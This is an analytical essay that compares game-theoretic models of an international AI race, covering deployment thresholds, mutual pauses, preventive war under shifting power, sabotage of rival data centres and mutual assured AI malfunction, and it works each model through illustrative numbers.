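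The cancellation depends on both states suffering equally. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 model of an AI race, places the risk only on developers that ignore safety, so a developer can avoid the danger by being careful. Tan's model removes this reason for caution. Tan's result gets stronger if each state believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. If the rival's π is 0.75 instead of 0.8, the deployment threshold in the example falls from 10 to 3.75 when D is 100. When D is 200, the state prefers to lead even if AGI is worth nothing to it, because it wants to prevent its rival from deploying a more dangerous system.

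### Where the models disagree

RAND's table contains Tan's result. If the rival accelerates, a country gets 60 − c by accelerating and 44 − c by holding back, so accelerating is better by 16 for any value of c. The models disagree because RAND also considers the case where the rival holds back. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as "the default" and compares leader with follower, which leaves out the case where neither deploys.

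Adding that case to the example changes the conclusion. If neither state deploys, each gets 0, which is better than −12. A state that waits then expects −20 multiplied by the chance that its rival deploys.

| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Value of deploying | Value of following | Waiting is better if the rival's chance of deploying is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 60 per cent |
| 200 | −32 | −40 | 80 per cent |
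| 1,000 | −192 | −200 | 96 per cent |

The prospect of a worse catastrophe does deter deployment here, unless the rival is certain to deploy. Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only make governments raise their estimates of D. But if the disaster also persuaded each government that the other might now wait, it could slow the race a great deal.

The models also differ on whether one side's restraint makes the world safer. In RAND's model it does not, because one country accelerating is enough to impose all of c. In Tan's baseline model, the probability of a safe system is the same whichever state deploys it. Tan assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research but compares the payoffs at a single moment, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of waiting longer.

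In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. A leader that pauses reduces the danger as safety research catches up, even if its rival is still racing from behind. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing (slowing down to let safety catch up) are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is.

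To illustrate with the model's payoffs, suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced and by 6 per cent if they kept pace with safety research, and that racing carries a constant annual risk of disaster. The firms do better by pacing together if that risk is above about 4 per cent a year. Even then, each may race because it expects the other to. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but Fudenberg and Koh find that it can't by itself eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms race. They model profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

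Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs instead of relying on trust. A regulator could require the leader to deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified system. However, the full deterrent in the model is 2D, twice each state's loss from a global catastrophe, which no state could pay. The leader could also share its gains. In the example with D at 100, giving the follower about 42 per cent would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states combined. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea to the Armstrong model. Between states, however, prize-sharing faces the commitment problem. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals) could stop sharing, and the follower would know this before the race ended.

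### Why a leader might pause before a laggard

Governments might also pause out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility for artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant domains. The preprint has not undergone peer review, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

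In the model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, and C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. Each country either races or pauses. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. The frontrunner's lead is Δ, and σ measures how uncertain the result is. With Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the frontrunner wins 88 per cent of the time if both countries make the same choice.

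Let s be the safety level of a country that races (0.85), let L be a country's chance of losing if both pause, and let b be (1 − s)/σ, the boost from racing. A country prefers to pause when:

- its rival pauses and C > W(1 − exp(−b))L/(1 − s) − 1
- its rival races and C > sW(exp(b) − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1

The frontrunner pauses more readily because its L is small. With W = 1 and the values above, it always pauses if the laggard does, and it pauses against a racing laggard once C exceeds 1.35. The laggard joins a pause only once C exceeds 3.56. If the countries are level, a mutual pause becomes possible when C reaches 1.59, but both racing remains an equilibrium until C reaches 8.86.

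| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Countries level (Δ = 0) | Frontrunner ahead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The difference arises because a pause by the frontrunner reduces the risk of catastrophe far more than a pause by the laggard. A frontrunner that pauses against a racing laggard still wins 62 per cent of the time, and the overall risk falls from 15 per cent to under 6 per cent. A laggard that pauses against a racing frontrunner reduces the risk only to 14.6 per cent. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a frontrunner that has paused. A frontrunner's pause could therefore encourage the laggard to speed up.

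Reducing the value of winning would make the laggard more willing to pause. If W falls to 0.7, the laggard's threshold for joining a pause drops from 3.56 to 2.19. More uncertainty about who will win also helps, and doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold to 1.57. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the countries always wins in their equations, so σ measures only uncertainty about which country wins.

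The model's definition of a pause is a larger problem. A country that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still develops superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe. That is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a moratorium. If a pause only delayed the same danger, it would be worth less than the model implies. The thresholds also depend on the 15 per cent risk, which the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk from racing were 5 per cent, the laggard would join a pause only if C exceeded 5.93.

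Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are probably rising. They cite public warnings by AI researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they do not show whether a government puts C above or below 3.56. A government can also fund a safety institute while continuing to race.

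### The missing option to attack

These models share several simplifications. Except for Armstrong and colleagues' model, they focus on two players, and those that model states treat each as a single decision-maker. Most also assume the race ends when AGI arrives, although the loser might continue and build a dangerous system of its own. With more countries, each would have more rivals to trust, and a second-strike capability could make losing the race less damaging than the models assume.

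The most important omission for predicting war is that no player can attack. RAND includes conflict between great powers in c, but c is a fixed loss that comes with AGI, and neither country decides to start the conflict. Root's games add sabotage, which gives the trailing country another way to slow the leader.

An attack could overturn a pause that looks stable. In the moratorium model with W = 1 and Δ = 0.2, both countries pause when C is 5, and the laggard then has a 12 per cent chance of winning the prize, for an expected payoff of 0.12. Suppose, for illustration, that war would give it a 30 per cent chance of stopping the frontrunner and taking the prize, but would also reduce its payoff by 0.1. War would then be worth 0.2, so the laggard would prefer to attack. The frontrunner could offer it a larger share of the benefits, but that offer would face the commitment problem too. The laggard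 would also have to decide before AGI arrived, while an attack could still change the result.

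## Modelling preventive war when power shifts

A state that expects to lose a technology race will attack only if war is worth more to it than any settlement its rival could offer and keep. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) turned this comparison into a general condition for preventive war. Powell assumed that both sides know each other's strength and aims, so neither side fights because it misjudges the other.

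In the model, two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values next year's prize at a fraction δ of this year's. The prizes together are worth B = 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9. Either state can start a war, and the winner then keeps every later prize, less whatever the fighting destroys. V_D(t) and V_R(t) are the payoffs that the declining and rising states, respectively, can expect from a war that starts in year t.

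To keep the peace in year t, the rising state has to offer its rival at least V_D(t). It can give up the whole of this year's prize. It can also promise a share of later prizes, but nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than V_R(t+1), because next year it could get that much by fighting. War therefore follows if

V_D(t) > 1 + δ[B − V_R(t+1)]

The right-hand side is everything the rising state can credibly concede. The same condition can also take this form:

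δV_R(t+1) − V_R(t) > B − [V_R(t) + V_D(t)]

The left-hand side is how much the rising state's power grows in one year, and the right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting.

Suppose that δ is 0.9, war destroys a fifth of the prize, and the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 within a year. The declining state can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 from fighting now. Next year the rising state will be able to expect 5.6 from a war, so today it can credibly offer only 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 5.6) = 4.96. It would be willing to promise more, since an immediate war leaves it with 1.6, but the declining state would not believe the promise.

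As in Fearon's simpler example, the declining state fights to avoid a worse peace next year, even if it doesn't expect the rising state ever to attack.

### A two-year example

A shorter version makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. It uses these conventions, and the numbers are illustrative:

- The prize is worth 1 in each of two years, and both years count equally.
- The declining state would win a war with probability p1 in the first year and p2 in the second.
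- The winner holds the prize from the year of the war onwards.
- War costs each side c, once, whenever it comes.
- The rising state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer each year. It can give up that year's prize but nothing more.
- The declining state can always give way without fighting, so the second year is never worth less than 0 to it.

War in the first year is worth 2p1 − c to the declining state. Under the best possible peace, it gets 1 in the first year and, in the second, the larger of its war value, p2 − c, and 0. In the table, p1 is 0.7.

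| Cost of war (c) | Later chance of winning (p2) | War now | Best peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Peace |

In the first row, both states would do better with a binding treaty than with war. If the rising state could guarantee its rival 0.35 of the second year's prize, the declining state would get 1.35 in all and the rising state 0.65, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war. Without one, the rising state could cut its rival's share to 0.1 in the second year, and the declining state would accept it. In the second row, peace is possible, but only if the rising state gives up at least 0.9 of the first year's prize.

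With these conventions, war follows when p2 and c are both below 2p1 − 1, which is 0.4 here. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) derives an equivalent rule for low war costs and no discounting, in which war breaks out if the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles. That chance starts at 0.3 in the example, so war follows if it rises to 0.8 but not if it rises only to 0.5.

Small changes in c do not affect this rule. A higher cost makes war less attractive now, but it also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later, and the two effects cancel. That result depends on who makes the offers. If the declining state could make the final offer in the second year, it would get p2 + c instead of p2 − c. In the first row, that would raise the value of peace to 1.3 and leave the state indifferent between peace and war. To judge whether a particular power shift is dangerous, a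 modeller therefore has to decide how much bargaining power the weaker side will keep.

### Nuclear costs and the worst possible peace

The table's third row roughly represents two nuclear-armed states. When c is 1, each side loses the equivalent of a whole year's prize by fighting. The declining state knows it will get nothing in the second year, because its threat to fight will not be credible, but it still does better by waiting than by fighting. The rising state needs to concede only 0.4 in the first year. Even a state certain to win could not gain by attacking, because its payoff from war, 2 − 1 = 1, would be no more than the most it could get from peace.

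Powell's longer model gives a similar result. If both states are very patient and war destroys a share w of everything at stake, a one-year shift in power causes war when it raises the rising state's chance of winning by more than w/(1 − w). This threshold is 0.25 when war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. When war destroys half, the threshold is 1, so a one-year shift cannot cause war because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

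These calculations assume that, in peace, the declining state can lose only the disputed prize. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might fear losing much more, including its independence. Suppose the rival would take something else worth L, either in the second year or after winning a war. With p1 at 0.7 and c at 1, war is worth 0.4 − 0.3L and waiting is worth 1 − L, so the state prefers war if L is above about 0.86. If c is 10, L has to be above about 13.7. High costs therefore remove the motive for preventive war only if leaders believe they could tolerate the peace that follows.

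Powell describes another motive for war that does not need a shift in power. A state may fight once to avoid paying to deter its rival forever. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war". In the version of Powell's model with patient states, at least one state prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of the two sides' combined resources than they spend on arms each year. If they spend 12 per cent and war would destroy 10 per cent, peace fails even if attackers have no advantage. An expensive AI race could strengthen this motive, although spending on AI also produces useful civilian goods, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than 12 per cent.

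### Slow shifts and delayed wars

Krainin (2015) found a condition under which a slow but persistent shift in power is enough to cause a preventive war. Powell's condition can make such gradual changes look safe because it compares only one year with the next. Krainin also showed that a shift may cause war only after some delay. His result links the bargaining models to power transition theory, an older school that explains great-power wars by decades of unequal growth.

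Extending Powell's inequality over several years shows how small changes can add up. The rising state can give up no more than the whole prize in each of the next k years, and after that it will insist on its new war value. War therefore follows if the shift δ^k V_R(t+k) − V_R(t) exceeds the bargaining surplus for some k. Suppose again that war destroys a fifth of the prize and that the rising state's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The table shows the largest shift as a multiple of the surplus, so war follows when the figure is above 1.

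| How the shift happens | Next year worth 0.9 of this year | Next year worth 0.99 of this year |
|---|---|---|
| All in one year | 1.7 (war) | 2.0 (war) |
| Five points a year for ten years | 0.3 (peace possible) | 1.7 (war) |

No single year of the slow shift comes close to the limit in either column. But a very patient state cares so much about the distant future that even ten years of full concessions cannot make up for a permanently weaker position. Whether a shift counts as fast therefore depends on both the technology and how far ahead leaders look.

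Wars can also come late because the declining state has no reason to fight until its power is about to fall. In a three-year version of the earlier example, p1 is still 0.7 and c is still 0.1, but the fall to 0.2 comes in the third year. The states could divide the first year's prize 0.7 to 0.3 and fight in the second year. Each would do as well as in an immediate war, or slightly better if it preferred to delay the cost. Extra concessions in the first year would not prevent the war, because by the second year the declining state would already have received them and would face the same choice. A few peaceful years after a rival begins to pull ahead are therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed.

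### Trading away future power

A rising state whose growth might provoke an attack could agree to grow less. Chadefaux added this option to the two-year model by letting the states bargain over the resources that determine who would win a war, and found that war never happens in equilibrium, however large or fast the expected shift. In the example, the rising state could hand over or destroy enough weapons to raise the declining state's chance of winning in the second year from 0.2 to 0.4. The declining state would then be willing to wait. The rising state would get 0.7 over the two years, compared with 0.5 from war, and would still be stronger than when it started.

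This kind of concession is more credible than a promise because it changes what the rising state can do later. Chadefaux gives the Cuban missile crisis as an example. The Soviet Union's bargaining position would have improved sharply once its missiles in Cuba were operational, and the two sides avoided war by negotiating over the missiles themselves. Demilitarised zones and troop withdrawals work similarly, but they don't always succeed. France ordered its troops to pull back ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914, and Germany declared war on France four days later.

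Chadefaux blames the failures on third parties, domestic politics and fungibility. A state that disarms to reassure one rival may expose itself to another. It may also need the same resources for other purposes. His basic model assumes that weapons have no value except in war, which is reasonable for missiles but not for factories, ports or computer chips.

Powell's model of domestic politics shows how a leader's position at home can block a settlement. Suppose a state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. The state as a whole would accept any share of the prize above 0.48. But its leader has an even chance of keeping power after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory, and whichever faction holds power must give the other a fifth of the state's resources. The leader would reject anything below 0.71, but the rival will concede at most 0.68,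 so they fight a war from which neither country gains.

Concessions can also shift power and so make further concessions necessary. In an unpublished 1996 paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that states never fight over territory if each small transfer changes the balance of power only slightly, because the stronger side can keep its demands just small enough to avoid a war. Giving up a mountain pass is more dangerous because it could make the next demand much harder to resist.

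Alliances offer some evidence that governments can manage sudden shifts in power. *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith, 2021) examines wars between 1817 and 2007 and finds little sign that states attacked to prevent an alliance, even though a new alliance can change the balance of power more than years of economic growth. In the paper's model, two prospective allies try to bring an alliance into force, succeed with probability r in each period, and can meanwhile offer concessions to the state they are uniting against. If the shift is too large and too fast, no concession is enough to prevent an attack. The allies often do better by making their alliance weaker or slower to take effect, which makes a bargain possible.

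German unification followed this pattern in 1990. The Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO after receiving large loans, limits on NATO troops and time to withdraw its own forces. The loans also show that real governments can sometimes offer more than the current year's prize. In the first row of the two-year table, an extra payment of 0.2 would have been enough to prevent war.

Benson and Smith also found that very fast shifts leave little time to attack. If r is 0.9, the alliance has a 90 per cent chance of coming into force before its target can respond. This result depends on the order of moves in their model, where the allies always make the first attempt. A state that saw a shift coming years ahead could act before the attempt began. The rising state might then not make the attempt. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* reports this result, from his work with Alexandre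 Debs, for investments that rivals can see.

### The prize, the shift and the concession in an AI race

To apply these models to AI, a modeller must first decide what is at stake. If the United States and China were competing only for influence over trade rules or technical standards, the damage from a nuclear war would be many times greater than anything either could win. That comparison changes if each expects the winner to control the loser's future. L in the two-year example should include this fear, which matters more than any estimate of AI profits.

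A shift in power is a change in what a state could win by fighting or threatening to fight. A better AI model or a faster-growing economy matters only to the extent that it changes what the state could win. If AGI left both countries' nuclear deterrents intact, as Fearon expects, the shift might be small even if the technical lead were enormous. Leaders act on the shift they expect, but their expectations are hard to observe. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* gives this as one reason the theory is hard to test statistically.

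A leading state could offer several kinds of concession, and they differ in how easily it could take them back.

| Concession | Could the leader take it back after reaching AGI? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Money or territory now | Only by force | The leader can give only what it already has |
| A share of later AI profits | Yes, by not paying | Its value depends on the rival's remaining leverage |
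| Online access to the leader's AI | Yes, by switching it off | The rival comes to depend on the leader |
| Chips or copies of AI models | Not easily, but they become obsolete | The rival can use them for weapons |
| Limits on the leader's own development | Yes, if it can restart quickly | Secret work is hard to detect |

Transferring chips or copies of models would come closest to Chadefaux's solution because it would change the balance of power. But his basic model fits AI badly, since the same chips can be used to design drugs or missiles and no government could give up only their military use. Strengthening the laggard might also make the race closer, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a close race can tempt both sides to neglect safety. Limits on development avoid that problem, but they reassure a rival only if it would notice a violation in time to respond.

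AGI might also create so much wealth that a small share would satisfy everyone. As a rough test, suppose that in the two-year example AGI raises the second year's prize from 1 to 10, while c stays at 0.1 and the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 0.7 to 0.2. If war in either year would destroy the AI and leave the prize at 1, the new wealth makes no difference. The declining state could expect only 0.1 from fighting in the second year, so the rising state would offer it no more than that. Peace is then worth 1.1 to the declining state and war now is worth 1.3, as before. If a first-year war would prevent AGI but a second-year war would leave it intact for the winner, peace is worth 1 + 10 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.9, and the declining state waits even though its share will be small. But if the winner of a first-year war would also get the larger prize, fighting at once is worth 0.7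 × 11 − 0.1 = 7.6, and the declining state attacks.

The hope also fails if AGI leaves the declining state with no chance of winning. Peace is then worth only 1 to the declining state, because the rising state has no reason to share anything in the second year. Even a war that destroyed the AI would be better. In this model, the declining state can therefore believe promises of abundance only if it would still have some chance of winning the new wealth by force.

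### How serious is the danger?

The case for a serious risk of war starts from the premise that, by definition, no rival could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Countries today have some reason to trust each other's treaty commitments, because a state that breaks a treaty can expect to lose trade and future cooperation. A state with a decisive advantage would lose very little by breaking its earlier promises, so its rivals would have no such reason to trust them. This is dangerous even if the leading state has no hostile plans. Its rivals might much prefer a share of its new wealth to a nuclear war, but they would have to rely on its goodwill forever, and they might decide to fight while they still could.

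Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause one. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

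Each of these doubts corresponds to a number in the two-year example. Disbelief keeps the expected p2 high, a strike that would probably fail means a low p1, and nuclear retaliation means a high c. Even if c is only 0.1 and there is nothing to hope for in the second year, an attack is better than the best peace only if its probability of success is above 0.55. The model assumes that the rival would concede everything it could, so a government offered much less might attack at lower odds.

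Disbelief is the least dependable of the three protections. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins, and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it saw its rival's AI improving itself very rapidly. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Leaders could then enter the same war through a dispute they already take seriously, without deciding to attack a rival's data centres.

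Better information about a rival's AI might not prevent war. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become convinced that it could not satisfy Hitler, rather than because it misunderstood his demands. Inspections could reassure a government that its rival is years away from AGI, but they could also show the government that it has only months left to act. They would reduce the risk of war more reliably if the two sides had already agreed on what to do if the rival was that close.

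AI might eventually ease the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help countries monitor arms agreements and make binding commitments. A leading state might, for example, build a system that refused to help it dominate other countries. Before power shifted, its rivals would need to verify the design and be sure that nobody could alter it later. If the technology for such commitments arrives only with AGI, it comes too late for a state deciding whether to attack.

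The models also assume that war settles a dispute permanently, but a strike on data centres rarely would. The damaged programme could recover within a few years, and the attacker would then face the same choice again. A delay is worth much less than the permanent victory in Powell's model, so the case for a major war is weaker. The attacker might still choose a smaller attack, which would only delay the programme but would also do the attacker less harm.

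## Modelling sabotage and limited attacks under uncertainty

A government that would never start a major war over AI might still sabotage a rival's training run or bomb a data centre. Attacks like these harm the attacker less than a war would, but the attacker usually has to decide without knowing how far the rival's programme has come. Powell's condition for preventive war does not cover this case, because both states in his model know how power is about to shift.

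### When a strike is worth its cost

A state that is unsure about its rival gains from a strike if

belief × chance of success × loss avoided > cost

Belief is the probability that the rival's programme is close to a dangerous capability. The loss avoided is what the attacker would lose if the programme succeeded, and the cost includes any retaliation. Suppose the belief is 0.3, the strike's chance of success is 0.4, the loss avoided is 100 and the cost is 20. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12, which is less than the cost, so the strike is not worthwhile. If new intelligence raises the belief to 0.6, the expected gain rises to 24 and the strike becomes worthwhile. The attacker breaks even at a belief of 0.5.

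Much of the cost may come from the risk of a wider war. The cost of 20 could consist of 5 in direct costs and 15 from a 5 per cent chance of a war costing 300. If that chance doubles to 10 per cent, the total cost rises to 35, and the attacker should hold back even at a belief of 0.6.

The calculation so far assumes that a successful strike ends the programme for good. Suppose instead that it delays the programme by six months, and that delaying a loss of 100 for that long is worth 5. Bombing, which costs 20, would then be a net loss even if the attacker were certain of both its target and its success. A delay is worth more if the attacker can use the time. With a 20 per cent chance of catching up or reaching an agreement within the six months, the delay is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24. At a belief of 0.6 and a 0.4 chance of success, the expected gain from bombing is still only 5.8. But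 at the same belief, a cyberattack that costs 2 and has a 0.2 chance of causing the same delay has an expected gain of 2.9. If attacks only delay a programme by months, one would therefore expect much more sabotage than bombing.

The attacker could also wait for better intelligence. In the earlier example of a strike that ends the programme for good, with a belief of 0.6 that the threat is real, striking now is worth 24 − 20 = 4. If waiting a month would reveal the truth, the attacker would strike only a real threat, and waiting would be worth 0.6 × (40 − 20) = 12. However, if the chance of success fell from 0.4 to 0.25 during that month, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × (25 − 20) = 3, and the attacker should strike now on the evidence it has. Fast progress in AI is dangerous partly because it can leave no time to check whether a threat is real.

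### When the target chooses whether to arm

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military. Bargaining models of preventive war usually treat such shifts as outside the state's control, like economic growth. In Debs and Monteiro's model, one state decides whether to arm, and its rival decides whether to attack before the new weapons are ready. If the rival can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the state from arming, and peace lasts. If the investment might go undetected, the state is tempted to finish arming before its rival can respond, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone.

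A simplified version shows why some of these attacks hit innocent states. Suppose a finished programme is worth 10 to the target and costs 8 to build. The attacker still faces a loss of 100, and a strike costs 20 and ends the programme with probability 0.4. If the attacker can see the programme, it will strike, so arming is worth only 0.6 × 10 − 8 = −2 to the target, and the target does not arm.

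If the attacker cannot see the programme, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. A target that expected no strike would arm, and an attacker that expected arming would strike. But a target that expected a strike would not arm, leaving nothing to strike. In equilibrium, each side therefore acts unpredictably. The target arms just often enough to leave the attacker indifferent between striking and holding back, and the attacker strikes just often enough to leave the target indifferent between arming and not arming.

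| Chance that a strike ends the programme | Chance that the target arms | Chance of a strike | Share of strikes that hit an unarmed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.8 | 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 75 per cent |

More effective strikes deter arming and make attacks rarer, but a larger share of the attacks are mistakes, because an attacker with a better weapon will act on weaker suspicion. Debs and Monteiro similarly concluded that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. Better intelligence helps both sides. In the first row, if the attacker could catch an arming target more than half the time and never raised a false alarm, the target would not arm and the attacker would have no reason to strike without evidence.

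Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had found that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than Western governments had believed, so the lack of evidence in 2003 did little to reassure the Bush administration. The administration also expected an invasion to have a low cost and to end any programme permanently. If, for illustration, the cost of war is 5, its chance of success is 0.95 and the loss it would avoid is 100, then war is justified by a belief that there is just over a 5 per cent chance that Iraq has a programme.

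The case fits the model well, but historians dispute how much the fear of Iraqi weapons mattered compared with other American motives. Saddam Hussein also feared Iran, which gave him a reason to leave some doubt about his weapons. A model with one attacker and one target leaves this out. An innocent state could be in an even worse position in an AI race. A data centre that trains commercial products looks much like one that trains a military system, so a state that is not seeking a decisive advantage may have no easy way to prove it.

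### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that threats of sabotage could restrain the race to build a dominant AI. A state that rushes to build one endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. Its rivals would therefore disable the project by covertly degrading its training runs or, if necessary, physically attacking its data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already approaching it.

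MAIM is close to the case in which Debs and Monteiro find that peace holds, because it relies on rivals being able to detect and stop a dangerous project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) identifies both as weak points. A project's security would have to be strong enough to keep its technology from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. These conditions probably hold while training leading AI systems takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they might not if researchers found a way to use far fewer.

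States also have strong reasons to protect their projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if they succeed in keeping out hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. In the earlier example, better security might cut a cyberattack's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1. The attack's expected gain would then be 1.4, less than its cost of 2, so it would no longer be worthwhile. The rival would have to choose between tolerating the project and bombing it.

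*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the comparison with nuclear deterrence and its policy implications. Mazarr restated their main objection in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues that the threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM could reply that sabotage only has to make the attempt not worth its cost, even if it does not destroy the whole programme. In the arming example, the threat of a visible strike deters the target as long as the strike has more than a 20 per cent chance of ending the programme. This threshold is low because the project was barely worth its cost. If the project were worth 100 and still cost 8, a strike would need more than a 92 per cent chance of success to deter the target.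 The objection is therefore strongest for the governments that expect the most from AGI, which are also the ones most worth deterring.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney restates the argument for MAIM as three claims that lead to two conclusions, then reviews the grounds for them. Separating the claims is useful because doubts about each one compound. If an argument needs three independent claims, each with a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 34 per cent.

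Sabotage may also fail to produce restraint because each side can gain from it whatever the other does. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In an illustrative version, each country grows by 5 if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 and the victim's by 3. If each country values its own growth minus half of its rival's, sabotage leaves it better off by 0.5 whatever its rival does.

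| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 3 |
| A sabotages B | 3, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each country gains 0.5 by adding sabotage, whatever its rival does, so both add it and end up much worse off. This result depends on how much they care about relative position. If each cared less than a third as much about its rival's growth as about its own, neither would gain by adding sabotage.

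Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes competition worse. Repeated play made restraint possible in the simple arms race and in the RAND game, but it cannot do so if a breakthrough would end the contest. Root's last extension adds shared dangers, which could make cooperation possible. In the table, a shared danger that lowered the saboteur's payoff by more than 0.5 would remove the temptation to sabotage.

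### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

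Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework from the later version: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available ways to stop it, the costs of those methods, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival appears. The second and third correspond directly to terms in the decision rule. The first and fourth determine how much a state would lose by waiting, since even a huge shift in power is harmless if the rival that gains it will never use it.

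The low estimate makes sense because a leader would attack early only if they expected a decisive and irreversible shift in power, believed that the rival meant to exploit it ruthlessly, and believed that force could prevent it without causing a general war that was just as bad. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the first belief is hard to sustain, because the trailing state has time to catch up. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that rival armed forces adapt and that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory rare. If policymakers accept that the first state to reach AGI would gain only a modest advantage, they have less reason to attack early.

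Burdette and Demelash's second finding is plausible for a reason their abstract does not give. A state trying to prevent a monopoly must attack before anyone knows whether AGI will work or what it can do. A state that already has AGI knows that it works, and may have gained better weapons and intelligence from it. Suppose these advantages raise both the belief and the chance of success to 0.6 and lower the cost to 15. The expected gain is then 36 against a cost of 15, compared with 12 against a cost of 20 for the state in the first example. The state leading the race could therefore be the more dangerous one.

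Some American analysts already discuss such attacks. In a report for CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, Stokes examined the choices policymakers would face at each stage of AGI's emergence. Stokes wrote that if China came close to AGI through a surprise breakthrough, the United States should consider extreme actions, including military strikes on Chinese data centres before the system was complete. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

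Burdette and Demelash recommend making AI infrastructure harder to attack, with data centres that are dispersed, hardened and able to replace one another. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a broader approach for the United States, which would protect its AI industry and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less to lose by waiting, so it has less reason to strike.

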